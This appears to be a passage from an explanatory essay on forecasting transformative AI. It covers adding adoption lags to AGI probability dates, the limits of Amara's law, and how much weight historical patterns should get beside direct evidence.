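A long fall in investment after a period of hype could delay advances in AI capability, because researchers would have less computing power. AI's earlier booms are also a reason to be cautious about predicting capability, since researchers then expected machines to match people far too soon. But those errors are evidence about the forecasts and methods of the time, and forecasters can now test what current systems do.

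The two kinds of date also require different evidence. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of how AI might develop through 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo accepted this criticism. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it agrees with Wise's finding that people predict technologies better than their effects.

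According to Narayanan, AI nearly matched human translators almost a decade ago, yet the number of people employed as translators has stayed roughly stable. AI may still have affected translation, because people may be translating far more text than before. A forecast of when AI will have an impact therefore depends on the measure chosen, such as employment or the amount of text translated.

### Adding a lag to a capability forecast

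A forecaster can get from a capability date to an impact date by adding an estimate of the time in between. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of existing by 2030, 50 per cent by 2035 and 75 per cent by 2050. The remaining 25 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. If the economy takes a fixed number of years to change after AGI exists, every date moves back by that amount:

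| Event | 30% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
| Transformative effect after 5 years | 2035 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Transformative effect after 25 years | 2055 | 2060 | 2075 |

Two people can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still differ by 20 years on when transformative AI will. With the short lag, there is a 30 per cent chance of a transformative effect by 2035, and with the long lag almost none. Clark's forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. If automated research is enough to produce a transformative effect, adding the lag gives a 60 per cent chance of that effect by the end of 2033 with the short lag, or 2053 with the long one.

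Someone who thinks the two lags equally likely should average the probabilities for each year rather than add 15 years. The chance by 2035 is then 15 per cent, halfway between 30 and zero. By 2055 it is just over 50 per cent, halfway between 75 and 30.

History doesn't settle which lag is better. Five years is close to the internet's average adoption lag of six, but adoption only means that a country has begun to use a technology. Twenty-five years is less than American factories took to get large gains from electric motors. Brooks would add more than 50 years, which moves the middle date in the example past 2085. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a contribution he made 40 years ago to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, which took 30 years to start becoming practical.

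Assuming that firms start adapting only when AGI arrives may overstate the wait for transformative AI, because they are already adapting to weaker AI. Suppose they need 25 years in total and started in 2022. If AGI arrives in 2035, they would need another 12 years and finish in 2047, whereas counting all 25 years from 2035 would give 2060. This assumes that what firms learn from today's chatbots and agents will still be useful. If AGI makes them reorganise again, most of the 25 years would still lie ahead.

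Transformative AI might also arrive without AGI. Narayanan thinks today's models could already transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people make them more reliable, connect them to other systems and change the rules that restrict their use. On that view, the transformation wouldn't begin with the arrival of any single capability, and a delay in AGI would matter less than the table suggests.

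OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to heavy daily use within about eight months, which shows how short the lag in adoption can be in good conditions. But they work for the company that builds the agents and understand the technology unusually well, so a bank or a hospital would probably take much longer.

### Can Amara's law give an early date?

Under Amara's law, people underestimate a technology's effects only after the crossing point, where overestimation ends. Transformative AI should therefore come sooner than people expect only if they expect it after that point. Nobody knows when that point is for AI, so the law can't give the early date that some people hope to get from it.

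We can't tell from Ridley's estimate of 15 years whether a forecast of transformative AI in 2035 is too early or too late, because AI has several possible starting dates. The crossing point is 2027 if we count from the start of the deep-learning boom in 2012, which would make the forecast too late, but 2037 if we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022, which would make it too early.

Even a forecaster who knew the crossing point would learn only whether to expect an event before or after the predicted year, not how far from it. If people expect transformative AI in 2100 and it arrives in 2090, they have underestimated the long run, as Amara's law predicts, but 2090 is still decades away.

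Amara's law also applies only if AI's long-run effects can exceed the forecast. They could easily exceed a forecast that AI will speed up office work slightly, but could hardly exceed one that machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people.

### How much weight should the patterns get?

The patterns deserve little weight, perhaps a tenth, beside direct evidence in estimating when AI will have transformative capabilities. Researchers can measure what AI systems do, how quickly they improve and how much computing power developers have, while the history of AI hype consists of only two completed booms and a third still under way. The history deserves some weight, however, because benchmarks can overstate practical ability and an investment crash could slow research.

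The patterns deserve more weight, perhaps about half, in estimating an impact date. There is less direct evidence about that date, because AI has not yet changed most firms much, whereas the history of adoption covers dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. That history leaves out technologies that never caught on, but the omission matters less for someone who already expects AI to succeed and only wants to know how long it will take.

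These weights are judgements, but they can change the estimate a lot. If direct evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance of an event by 2035 and history suggests 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 46 per cent when history gets a tenth of the weight and 30 per cent when it gets half.

Forecasters should rely less on history as evidence about AI's own adoption accumulates. If hospitals, banks and manufacturers began to reorganise around new models within a year or two, and their output rose as a result, it would be reasonable to shift towards expecting a short lag. Faster progress inside AI companies would be much weaker evidence, because those companies face few of the obstacles that slow other organisations.
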